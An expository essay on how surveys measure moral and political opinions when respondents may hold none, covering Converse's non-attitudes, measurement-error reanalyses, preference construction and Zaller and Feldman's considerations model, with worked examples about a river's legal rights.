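# Measuring Moral Views by Survey When Respondents May Have No Prior Opinion

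## What a survey answer can reveal about a prior opinion

People answer survey questions about public and moral matters even when they have never considered them, yet those who use the results usually treat the answers as reports of opinions that people already held. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have argued since the 1960s about what such answers measure. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems on human judgments and researchers give the systems questionnaires.

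Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Marta all tick "agree" next to a survey statement that few people have thought about: "A river should have legal rights of its own, which a guardian can defend in court." Ruth heard about a law of this kind two years ago, argued over it with her brother and decided she was in favour. Daniel and Marta had never met the idea before the survey. Daniel already believed that anything people can injure, and which cannot defend itself, ought to have someone to speak for it, and he applied that belief to the river. Marta thought the sentence sounded reasonable, and she would have ticked "agree" just as readily next to "Only human beings should have legal rights."

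Ruth has a prior opinion, which is an evaluation she held before anyone asked. Daniel had no opinion about the rights of rivers before the survey, so he gives a constructed answer, which he works out on the spot from a value he already held. Marta had no prior opinion either, and her answer follows the wording of the question. The political scientist Philip Converse called an answer from someone with no prior opinion a non-attitude. Strictly, the term covers both Daniel's answer and Marta's, so it is too coarse to use alone, because it doesn't separate answers based on existing values from answers that depend on the questionnaire or on chance.

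Ruth, Daniel and Marta all ticked "agree", but their answers would differ under other conditions. If the statement were reversed, Ruth and Daniel would switch to "disagree" while Marta would still agree. If a question about farmers in a drought came just before it, Daniel might think of a different principle, while Ruth, who has heard that objection from her brother, would probably keep her answer. A single answer can't show these differences. Asking respondents whether they had considered the matter before helps somewhat, but Marta may say yes to that question too.

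### The four steps of answering

Psychologists broadly agree on how a careful respondent answers a survey question. According to *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), the respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines what they recall into a single judgment, and translates that judgment into one of the available responses. The questionnaire can affect the answer at each step.

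Respondents first have to understand the question, and they read a questionnaire by the rules of ordinary conversation, assuming that whoever wrote it had a reason for every part. Krosnick reports that they expect background information early in a question and the important points late, so they give the later points more weight. They also read meaning into arbitrary numbers, and a scale from −5 to +5 can produce different answers than a scale from 0 to 10. Ruth knows what "legal rights" for a river would involve, but Daniel and Marta have to guess, mostly from the questionnaire itself.

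At the second step, recall, someone with a prior opinion may remember it. Others recall considerations, meaning any reasons or associations that incline them towards one side. Earlier questions affect which considerations come to mind easily, but this does not always make answers worse. Krosnick describes an experiment in which respondents strongly favoured whichever option they heard last. The tendency disappeared when the researchers first asked other questions on the same topic, presumably because those questions made it easier for people to recall what they knew.

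The form of the required answer affects how respondents weigh what has come to mind. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes a case in which respondents compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The researchers used that number to infer which programme each person would have chosen under the original figures, and only 4% of these inferred choices went to the programme that saved more lives. Both procedures concerned how people trade lives against money, but a survey organisation would have reported a public that puts lives first if it had asked for a choice, and nearly the opposite if it had asked for the missing figure.

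Then the respondent has to pick a response. According to Krosnick, people mostly keep to the listed options even when the best answer is missing. They lean towards the early options when they read the list, and more often towards the last ones when they hear it. Some people, including Marta, endorse any assertion in an agree/disagree question, a habit researchers call acquiescence. She may also have skipped recall and judgment entirely and looked to the wording for an answer she could defend if necessary. Krosnick uses the term satisficing for settling for a good-enough answer to save effort, and this would be an extreme form of it.

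Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides the process a little differently, beginning with the researcher specifying the question before the respondent has read anything. In the river example, the researcher chose to ask about the river's rights rather than its water quality or the cost of cleaning it. The respondent then has to understand the terms, articulate a value for that specific question from more general basic values, and express the value in public. Daniel articulates a value when he works out a view on the river from his broader belief about who needs protection. Fischhoff treats this as a normal part of evaluation rather than a malfunction.

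### Reliability and validity

Researchers judge a survey question by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not measurement error. Measurement error is the part of an answer that comes from the instrument or the occasion rather than the opinion. Validity is the extent to which the answers measure what the researcher means to measure. Researchers can't observe reliability directly, so they often estimate it by asking the same people twice and correlating the two sets of answers.

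Suppose that answers about the river, on a seven-point scale, have a variance of 4 across respondents. Differences in opinion about rivers account for 1 of the 4, lasting differences in how readily people agree with anything account for 2, and accidents of the day account for 1, with no correlation among these sources. Opinions and the readiness to agree persist to the second interview, but the accidents do not, so the correlation between the two interviews is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. This looks respectable, but opinions about rivers account for only a quarter of the variation. Treating the correlation as a measure of opinion counts the readiness to agree, a steady error, as opinion. Marta contributes to this error by ticking "agree" in January and again in June.

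Daniel also ticks "agree" both times, either because he applies the same principle each time or because the January interview left him with an opinion he did not have before. His answer is a good measure of his principle but a poor measure of what he thought about the rights of rivers in December, because he had no opinion about them then. A reliable answer therefore need not reflect a prior opinion, and whether it is valid depends on what the researcher wants to know.

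Krosnick cites evidence that rating scales are more reliable and more valid when every point has a label in words. But a clearer scale mainly helps someone like Ruth report an opinion she already has, and it cannot give Marta an opinion.

### Retrieving an opinion or constructing one

The choice of method depends on what there is to measure, and researchers disagree about that. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe the older view as an "article of faith" among students of value, choice and attitude. It holds that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, though perhaps not yet in words or numbers, and that careful questioning brings them out. On this view, a good question measures an opinion without changing it. But when people do not know what they want, questioning can add random error by confusing them, or systematic error by hinting at a correct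 response. It can also draw out unduly extreme judgments by suggesting that opinion on the matter is clearer and more coherent than it is.

Slovic takes the opposite view further. He argues that people often construct their preferences on the spot, using whatever method the task suggests, rather than reading them off a "master list." He illustrates this with a joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preference fits the third umpire best.

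His main evidence is an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer of two bets gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both yield nine chips on average. Players chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. If a person has a single ranking of the two bets, their choice and their prices should both reveal it, but for most of these players the choice and the prices gave opposite rankings.

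Economists saw this as a threat to their theory of rational choice, and some tried to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and designed experiments to test them. Among other things, they added incentives and had economists run the study, in case psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later tested whether people simply had circular preferences, and found that circularity explained only 10% of the reversals. In the other 90%, the method of asking had changed the ordering, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. Slovic acknowledges that two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The markets may have uncovered a preference that the earlier methods obscured, or they may have trained people to form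 one.

None of this shows that people construct every answer. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and health economists have found less construction than his claim might suggest. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* concludes that a minority of people may develop preferences about states of health during questioning, but that there is little sign of this in most cases. This is evidence against the strong version of the constructive view, but weaker evidence for stored opinions, because Daniel too would give the same answer after more reflection.

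A respondent may form an opinion during a survey from values they have long held, so the view that surveys reveal opinions and the view that they create them are partly compatible. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), urged survey designers to work as architects who help people build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. That is sensible advice for someone advising a patient or planning a wetland, but a researcher who follows it gives up on finding out what the public already thought.

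### Answers as social acts

Retrieval and construction both describe what happens inside a respondent's head. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a paper on public opinion research, objects that both treat the respondent as a machine. It compares retrieval to a vending machine and construction to an arcade claw machine, where the player gets whatever the claw picks up from a jumble of prizes. The paper argues that a survey is a lopsided conversation in which people use their answers to express an identity, stand by their party, or mock researchers they suspect of bias. In one example, a woman is so eager to vote that she crashes her car on the way to the polling station. If she later tells a survey that she voted, her answer is false, but it may describe her sense of civic duty better than a true answer would.

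This adds a case that the examples of Ruth, Daniel and Marta do not cover. Someone may have thought hard about rivers, decided against legal rights for them, and still tick "agree" to side with environmentalists. This person has a prior opinion, but the answer does not reflect it. The answer could also stay the same from one interview to the next.

It is hard to say how often this happens, and the example of voting suggests some caution. More people claim to have voted than did, and researchers long attributed this to a wish to look respectable. But Krosnick cites an experiment that significantly reduced false claims just by warning people that they might confuse one election with another and asking them to think carefully. Some of the false claims therefore came from bad memory rather than a wish to look respectable. *How We Do Things with Surveys* itself grants that reporting what is in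 one's mind is almost certainly the most important thing that goes on in surveys.

### Why moral questions are vulnerable

Moral surveys often use unfamiliar cases, sometimes on purpose. *A Computational Analysis of the Effect of Hard Choices* lists novel situations, for which people have not yet developed clear values, among the main sources of hard choices. A respondent with strong convictions about cruelty or property may never have considered how they apply to a river, but has only a few seconds to do so when answering a survey question about one.

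Principles also conflict, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that no universal scale of value exists, and that people can compare options only in terms of a particular value, which may depend on their goals or their state at the time. If they are right, a respondent can compare the river's claims with the farmers' by asking who suffers more or by asking who was there first, and get different answers. An earlier question, or one word in the statement, could determine which comparison comes to mind.

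People also look for reasons that sound good when they decide moral matters. In an experiment Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each was worth to them. In 41% of cases, they chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the nobler reasons favour the air.

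Pressing respondents to take a side can also change a survey's result. In *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, Cobb and Nance (2011) surveyed 663 adults in North Carolina. At first, 51% said they felt neutral about trade agreements, even though the state had lost some 380,000 manufacturing jobs since the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect. Among the rest, opponents slightly outnumbered supporters. When the questionnaire then pressed the neutral group to take a side, a majority in favour of trade agreements appeared. Among people who said they thought about trade often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one.

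About three quarters of the people who never thought about trade had picked the neutral answer. A neutral answer can also come from someone who is torn, but indifference is the likelier explanation for most of this group. Cobb and Nance did not, however, assign people at random to different versions of the question. Having no opinion on a tariff is also fairly easy to admit, and people may well feel worse admitting that they have none on whether something is wrong.

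### What the tests vary

One answer cannot show where it came from, so researchers change something and see whether the answer changes too. Some ask the same people the same questions at a later date, as in the study from which Converse drew his idea of non-attitudes. Others ask about an invented issue, such as a law that does not exist, on which nobody can have a prior opinion. Some vary whether they offer a no-opinion option, which gives respondents an easy way to decline. In order experiments, researchers change what people have just been thinking about, usually by giving random halves of a sample the same questions in different orders. In experiments with moral dilemmas, they keep the case but change its wording or the available answers. Researchers can also challenge people after they answer, by asking for reasons, supplying new facts, or handing back an altered record of their reply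 to see whether they defend it.

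## Evidence from interviewing the same people again

Ruth settled her view on rivers two years ago, so she should give much the same answer when an interviewer comes back, unless something has changed her mind. A person with no opinion has less reason to repeat an answer. Researchers therefore run panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions at intervals and count how many answers change. Many answers changed in an American panel from the 1950s, and political scientists still disagree about whether the respondents or the questions were the cause.

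### Converse's three interviews

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed a national panel in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined the panel's answers on eight policy issues, including school desegregation, foreign aid and guaranteed jobs. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 were on the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

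In a review of the dispute in *Nonattitudes*, Smith (1981) points out that the overall percentages for and against barely moved. The totals alone would have suggested that public opinion was very steady. If the changes in individual answers were real changes of mind, almost equal numbers of people must have switched in each direction.

Converse could also predict a person's answer in 1960 as well from their 1956 answer as from their 1958 answer. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answer should have been the worse predictor, because there had been more time for change.

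People's attachment to a political party was far more stable than their view on any policy. Among the policies, answers to questions about Black Americans were more stable than answers to most questions about foreign affairs. Answers were least stable on the statement that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse suspected that many respondents had never thought about the issue before and would not think about it again until the next interview.

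He also estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would stay on the same side over two years. He based that figure on their votes on bills, not on repeated interviews, so Smith considers the comparison weak.

### Fixed opinions or random answers

Converse asked what kind of change could produce correlations that were as high over four years as over two. Assuming only a few types of respondent, he found two possibilities. In one, some people remember their last answer and deliberately choose the opposite each time, which he dismissed as nonsensical. In the other, which he called the "black and white" model, some people have a fixed opinion and never change sides, while everyone else answers at random, as if tossing a coin, so nobody truly changes their mind. People answering at random switch sides half the time, so if 35% of people switch on a question, the model implies that 70% are answering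 at random.

Converse tested the model on the power and housing question, partly because little had happened in those years that would change a real opinion. If the model is right, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should have no correlation with their 1960 answers. Those who stayed on one side include both people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random but happened to choose the same side twice, so their answers should correlate, but not perfectly. From the whole-sample correlation of 0.24 between 1956 and 1958, Converse calculated that the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers should be 0 for the changers and 0.47 for the rest, and he found 0.004 and 0.49.

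The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse doubted that any of them would pass a significance test. To account for them, he added a small third group of people who had really changed their minds. He admitted that no decisive mathematical test could confirm this version, and that it depended on how well the model fitted the one question. For power and housing, he estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion, after also excluding people who had at some point said they had none.

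Converse did not think bad wording explained the instability, because the same wording worked well for people who cared about the issue. He searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had brought up a subject themselves. Their answers to the set questions on that subject were much more stable, and nearly as stable as party loyalty.

### Correcting for measurement error

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the panel and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the underlying opinions were stable and that vague questions and response categories caused almost all the inconsistency. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, came to a similar view with related methods. One of these, published by the sociologist David Heise in 1969, uses three interviews to separate unreliable answers from changing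 opinions.

Treat each answer as a true opinion plus an error. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the answers in interviews 1 and 2, and s₁₂ the correlation between the true opinions on those two occasions. Assume that the errors have no connection with the opinions or with one another, and that the question is equally reliable every time. The errors then weaken each correlation by the same factor, the reliability:

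r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

The first and third interviews require another assumption, that people's opinions in interview 1 affect those in interview 3 only through their opinions in interview 2. In that case the true opinions in interviews 1 and 3 correlate at s₁₂ × s₂₃, and so:

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability. Dividing the third by the second leaves only the stability:

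reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose all three correlations are 0.4, which is close to the pattern in the panel. The reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4, and the stability from the first interview to the second is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. According to the formulas, 60% of the variation in answers is error and true opinions did not change. If the question had no error and people were changing their minds, the two-year correlations could still be 0.4, but the four-year correlation would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

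With a variant of this method, Erikson estimated average stabilities of 0.87 and 0.97 for the two intervals, or 0.84 over the four years. Opinions could still change over a lifetime, since he calculated that the correlation would fall to 0.25 if the same rate of change continued for 32 years.

These results depend on the assumptions. If the 1958 answers had been less reliable than the others, for example because it was not a presidential election year, the formulas would have made opinions look more stable than they were. Erikson checked for this by predicting people's answers from their age, race, religion, education, occupation and region. The predictions worked best in 1958, which suggests that the answers that year were, if anything, more reliable.

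The formulas would also count a steady error, such as Marta's habit of agreeing, as opinion. Achen thought such habits were unlikely to explain his results, because the highest correlations after correction for error were between related questions where people with a consistent outlook had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other.

The larger difficulty is that this kind of model defines a person's "true opinion" as the average answer they would give over many repetitions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin also has an average, and it never changes. Erikson acknowledges in a note that, by this definition, every respondent has a true position. A population in which 40% of people have fixed opinions, split evenly between the sides, and 60% toss coins would also produce correlations of 0.4 at every interval, and the formulas would again indicate perfect stability. The formulas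 give good reason to think that few people had permanently changed their minds, but they can't show whether the error came from the question or from respondents who had no opinion.

Achen therefore compared different kinds of respondent. A vague question should confuse nearly everyone, whereas a lack of opinions should make the answers of uninformed people noisier. He estimated the error in each person's answers and found that differences between respondents explained very little of it. These estimates were rough, since each came from three answers, but Erikson's results supported Achen's. He found slightly more error among politically sophisticated people than among unsophisticated people. Erikson also noted that this comparison would miss people's interest in particular issues if that interest had little to do with general sophistication.

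### Leanings that look like coin tosses

People may also lean towards one side without always giving the answer they favour, which falls between holding a fixed opinion and tossing a coin. Suppose everyone gives their favoured answer with probability p = 0.9 on each occasion. They change sides between two interviews if they give that answer in only one of them, which has probability 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A mixture of 36% coin-tossers and 64% who never change gives the same 18%, because half of the coin-tossers switch.

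| Gives the same answer in | Everyone leans, p = 0.9 | 64% fixed, 36% coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 interviews | 82% | 82% |
| 3 interviews | 73% | 73% |
| 4 interviews | 65.6% | 68.5% |

The two populations must match through the first three interviews. When a question has two possible answers, anyone who does not answer the same way all three times gives different answers in exactly two of the three pairs of interviews. Between any two interviews, 18% of people change their answer, so the share who vary is 3 × 18% / 2 = 27%, whatever process causes the changes. The populations differ only at the fourth interview, by about three percentage points.

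Converse's test on changers doesn't separate the two populations either. Suppose half the people lean "for" and half lean "against". Someone who leans "for" has a 9% chance of answering "against" and then "for", and the same chance of answering in the reverse order. So does someone who leans "against". A changer's second answer therefore doesn't predict which way they lean or what they will say next, and the correlation is zero, as it is for coin-tossers. Among people who said "for" twice, 89% say it a third time in both populations. The correlation for everyone who stayed on one side is 0.78 in both.

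The zero correlation among changers is good evidence against lasting conversions, because people who had really changed their minds would have tended to stay on their new side. But it is weak evidence that people answer at random. On a typical question in the panel, 35% of respondents change sides. This could happen if 70% chose a side at random each time and the rest never changed, or if everyone had a favoured answer and gave it about 77% of the time.

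Converse considered the alternative that respondents who changed their answers understood the question well but were torn exactly 50–50. He thought this absurd because it meant that nobody had a 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 probability of choosing a given side, and he said the data could be explained without such people. But his test can't rule out people with these weaker leanings if the leanings are split evenly between the two sides.

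The political scientists John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued for something like these leanings in 1974. In Smith's account, they held that a person's underlying attitude is stable but their answers vary around it. The answers vary because of passing influences, and because people can't identify exactly what they feel and questions can't measure it exactly. Smith agrees that attitudes and answers differ, but he objects that Pierce and Rose assumed much of what they needed to prove. If every real attitude is stable by definition, any unstable answer will look like variation around a stable attitude.

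Converse (1974), in *Comment*, replied that readers would misunderstand their figures. One of their tables appeared to show that answers to the power and housing question in one interview accounted for 99% of the variation in the next, but the square of the ordinary correlation between the answers was about 10%. To the complaint that he had simplified the data by sorting people into two sides, he replied that he had run the test on four categories, which distinguished strong from weak agreement and disagreement. His test therefore used some information that the two-answer example above leaves out. He added that the other questions were unsuitable for the model because some people had really changed their minds about them. This meant that the poor fit on those questions did not count against the model, but it left a single question as the model's main support.

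Erikson found more direct evidence against random answers. He looked at people who had been inconsistent on both of two related questions. If they had been answering at random, their answers to the two questions should have been unrelated, but they tended to go together. On the five pairs of questions with the strongest links among consistent respondents, the association among these inconsistent people averaged 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, always in the expected direction. The groups were small, between 30 and 60 people, and the results were erratic, but random answers should not have produced this pattern. These people apparently had some general leaning, or were in a particular frame of mind that day, without a settled view on either policy.

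### People who waver and people who change their minds

A fourth interview gives more information about who is wavering. Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, used a Swiss study that interviewed people four times between December 1993 and autumn 1995 about six policies to reduce pollution from cars, such as speed limits, car-free zones and higher petrol prices. For each question, they analysed the respondents who had answered it all four times. Of these respondents, 669 had answered every question in all four interviews.

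Hill and Kriesi divided people into three groups, separately for each policy. Opinion holders always stay on the same side and never choose "no opinion". Durable changers switch sides once, or form an opinion once, and then keep it. Vacillating changers may give any sequence of answers, and their probability of giving each answer is the same every time they are asked. Hill and Kriesi's statistical model estimates how large each group is and how likely each person is to belong to it. Nobody can be certain which group a person belongs to, because a vacillating changer may give four matching answers by chance.

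Hill and Kriesi used the model to check a central part of Converse's theory. They reasoned that if the vacillating group has no opinions at all, its members should agree as often as they disagree. In their main article, *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (2001), they concluded that these people were probably ambivalent, with considerations on both sides, rather than answering at random. They also concluded that the results undermined the view that poor questions cause most of the instability.

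Hill and Kriesi's evidence against random answering is stronger than their evidence for ambivalence, because a habit of agreeing with statements could also make agreement more common than disagreement. The model can also put people with the same consistent leaning into different groups. Among people who give their favoured answer 90% of the time, about two thirds will give it in all four interviews and look like opinion holders, while the rest will look as if they wavered. In a sample of 669, the standard error on the share who never change is about 1.8 points, so the three-point difference in the table would be hard to detect from that share alone, but Hill and Kriesi also used the order of the answers and how strongly people felt.

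The first interview may also have given some people an opinion. Hill and Kriesi allowed for more changes after the first interview than after later ones, because earlier research had found that being questioned may prompt people to think an issue through.

### Averaging many questions

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the measurement-error argument in 2008. They combined answers to many questions on a broad subject, such as economic policy, into a single score, and found that these scores were much more stable than single answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, did the same with the same 25 economic questions, which an American panel answered in 1992 and 1996. Among the fifth of respondents who knew most about politics, the correlation over four years was 0.49 for a single question and 0.86 for all 25 combined.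 Among the fifth who knew least, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.52.

Averaging many weakly correlated questions can produce a reliable score because errors in different questions tend to cancel out. If every pair of questions correlates at c, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k questions as kc / (1 + (k − 1)c). With c = 0.2 and k = 25, this is 5 / 5.8 = 0.86.

But the score measures only what the questions have in common. Freeder and colleagues point out that averaging reduces every kind of random variation, including variation from people with mixed feelings or no firm view. It also dilutes real opinions about single questions. Suppose Daniel answers 25 questions about forests, whales, factory farms and rivers by applying his principle about protecting the defenceless to all of them. His average will hardly change from year to year, even if he has only ever considered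 a few of the subjects.

### Knowing which positions go together

Freeder and colleagues thought earlier researchers had compared the wrong groups of people. General knowledge of politics, such as knowing who holds which office, may have little to do with whether someone has a steady view on health insurance. They argued that knowing which positions belong to which political side should matter more. To measure this knowledge, they asked people to place the parties or candidates on each issue, and counted an answer as correct only if the person put them in the right order in both interviews.

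One analysis of an American panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976 combined four economic questions into one score. The correlation between people's scores in the two years was 0.57 for the fifth with the least general knowledge and only slightly higher, 0.67, for the fifth with the most. The gap was much larger between people who misplaced the candidates' positions on all four issues (0.36) and those who placed them correctly on all four (0.88). Only 8% of the panel, a few dozen people at most, got all four right, so the 0.88 is imprecise. However, six comparisons of this kind from the United States and Britain gave similar averages, 0.34 and 0.82.

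The difference also appeared within individuals. The same person was more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it than when they did not. A general tendency to answer carefully can't explain this, because it would affect answers on both issues. Erikson had warned that comparing people by overall sophistication would miss this kind of difference.

Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in people's opinions and not in the questions, partly because adding questions to the score did little to stabilize it for people who could not place the parties. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because averaging removes error efficiently only when the questions share a common leaning. Suppose each answer is 40% opinion and 60% error, and a person's opinions on four issues are unrelated. The average of the four answers is still 40%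 opinion and 60% error, because averaging shrinks both equally. Extra questions would therefore not stabilize the scores of people with firm but unusual combinations of views either. Freeder and colleagues note that less knowledgeable people often take strong positions in opposite ideological directions.

Studies of politicians, which Freeder and colleagues also cite, provide better evidence. In these studies, political elites gave much more stable answers than the public did to identical questions. If the wording alone made answers unstable, the politicians' answers should have been similarly unstable.

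On most issues, even people who knew where the parties stood gave stable answers only if they agreed with their own party. Those who disagreed with it changed their answers a good deal between interviews. On this basis, Freeder and colleagues estimate that between 20% and 40% of Americans have stable views on a given policy. Some of the difference between the two groups may be an artefact, because the researchers identified disagreement from answers in the first interview. A party supporter who gave an unusual answer that day would count as disagreeing and then probably return to the party's side in the next interview.

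A stable answer is also harder to interpret when it matches the position of the respondent's party. Some people choose a party because they care about an issue, and others adopt whatever position their party takes. Freeder and colleagues also raise the possibility that people with no view of their own simply remember the party's position when an interviewer asks. Someone who does this twice will give the same answer both times without having had an opinion on the policy before either interview. The 20% to 40% is therefore an estimate of how many people answer consistently. The share with a prior opinion could be lower, or it could be higher, because some people may have had a firm opinion in the first interview and a good reason to change it before the second.

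Moral and social questions were among the exceptions. On abortion, even people who could not place the parties gave moderately stable answers. People who knowingly disagreed with their party on abortion, women's rights or the legalisation of marijuana tended to keep their views. Most respondents had probably heard these issues debated for years. Few have heard anyone argue about the legal rights of a river, so if their answers to that question were equally stable, the reason would more likely be a general principle than a prior opinion.

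## Theories of how an answer is formed during the interview

Many people in the panel studies seem to have leaned towards one side of an issue without always giving the answer they favoured. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that this happens because most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and have never needed to reconcile them. In their account, people answer an interviewer's question from whichever of these come to mind, so the answer can change even when their beliefs have not.

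### Sampling from mixed considerations

The model assumes that most people have opposing considerations on most issues, and that they answer by averaging those they have in mind at that moment. It also assumes that chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but that people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. Someone who cares about an issue may weigh many considerations, while someone hurrying through a questionnaire may think of only one.

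Part of the evidence came from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 people about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he had many opinions on the subject and they supported different answers. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

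Suppose Daniel has seven considerations about giving the river legal rights. Five are in favour: a river can't defend itself, companies already have legal rights, pollution kills fish, people downstream drink the water, and he loved swimming in a river as a boy. Two are against: farmers need the water, and court cases are expensive. Whenever someone asks him, three of the seven come to mind, with every set of three equally likely, and he sides with the majority of those three.

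There are 35 possible sets of three. Daniel disagrees with the statement only if he thinks of both the farmers and the court costs, which happens in 5 of the 35 sets. He therefore agrees with probability 30/35, or 86%. If what he thinks of in one interview has no effect on the next, the formula 2p(1 − p) gives a 24% chance that he changes his answer. The result depends on how evenly his considerations divide:

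| Considerations for and against | Chance of agreeing | Chance of a different answer next time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 and 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 4 and 3 | 63% | 47% |

Someone with a single doubt never changes sides, because even when that doubt comes to mind, the other two considerations outnumber it. Mixed feelings therefore don't always make answers unstable. Stability also depends on how many considerations come to mind. If Daniel thought of only one of his seven each time, his chance of changing sides would rise from 24% to 41%, and if he thought of five, he would always agree.

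Suppose the interviewer has just asked about farmers in a drought, so Daniel is certain to think of them. He will agree only if the other two considerations he thinks of both favour the river, which is true of 10 of the 15 possible pairs. His chance of agreeing falls from 86% to 67%. Zaller and Feldman explain question-order effects this way.

Daniel held all seven considerations before the interview, but he had not combined them into a view on the river's rights, so his answer is constructed. The five-to-two balance is stable, and a correction for measurement error like Achen's would treat it as his true opinion. Zaller and Feldman think "true opinion" is a misleading term for a balance that the person has never worked out.

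### Reasons given in two interviews

Zaller and Feldman tested the model with a 1987 pilot study for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey programme. Interviewers questioned 457 people by telephone in May and 360 in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should cut services, and whether it should give special help to Black Americans. A random half of the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half heard the question, said what its main phrases brought to mind, and then answered.

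Coders judged which side each remark favoured and noted comments such as "That's a tough question." Over the two interviews, between 36% and 48% of people who explained themselves after answering showed some sign of mixed feelings on a given issue, compared with about 75% of those who talked before answering.

The lower figures probably understate how common mixed feelings are, because people explaining an answer mostly give reasons for it. But the 75% may be too high, because interviewers asked this group about each side in turn, for example about the government guaranteeing a living standard and then about letting people get ahead on their own. Marta could say something about rivers and something about farmers if someone asked her about both. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, their first report on the study, acknowledged that they could not distinguish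 deeply torn people from those who mentioned several ideas only because an interviewer had invited them to talk.

People with more conflicting remarks changed their answers more often. Among those who explained their answers after giving them, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both months. Only 50% to 59% of people whose remarks were evenly split did so, about what random answering would produce, although these groups had no more than 11 people each.

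Some of this link comes from the study's design. Someone who wants more spending in May and less in June, and justifies each answer, will have made remarks on both sides whatever caused the change. People who made their remarks before answering provide a fairer test. The link was weaker among them, with 73% to 88% of those whose remarks were consistent repeating their answers, compared with 54% to 63% of those whose remarks were evenly split. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker result mainly to coding errors, but it may also be closer to the link's real strength.

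Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answers. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher's reasons were consistent within each interview and conflicted only across the two. A survey that only asks people whether they feel torn could therefore miss many who will change their answers.

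Talking before answering did not make people's answers more stable, although one prediction was that thinking of more considerations first would do so. Among the least politically aware respondents, the correlation between May and June answers about guaranteed jobs was 0.45 for those who talked first and 0.68 for the others.

The two groups were not fully comparable, because only the people who answered first had an explicit way to say that they had no interest in the issue. Among the less aware, 38% of those who answered first gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who talked first, so the group that talked first contained more people with little to say. The difference also suggests that many less aware people will answer a question they would have declined if the interviewer had made declining easy. This is closer to Converse's view than to the view that citizens are torn between considerations.

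### Opinions the model leaves out

Zaller developed the model further in the book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, which also described how people pick up considerations from political leaders they trust. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the core of the model but said he had exaggerated the importance of the opinions it explains. Those opinions are mostly positions on issues that people state in surveys after hearing from political leaders.

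The book had neglected people who judge politics by what it does for a particular group, people who judge it by how well the country is doing, and "issue publics", Converse's term for the small groups who care strongly about one narrow matter. Ruth might belong to an issue public concerned with rivers. In a national sample, a few people like her would barely affect the average rate of instability, even if their own answers never changed.

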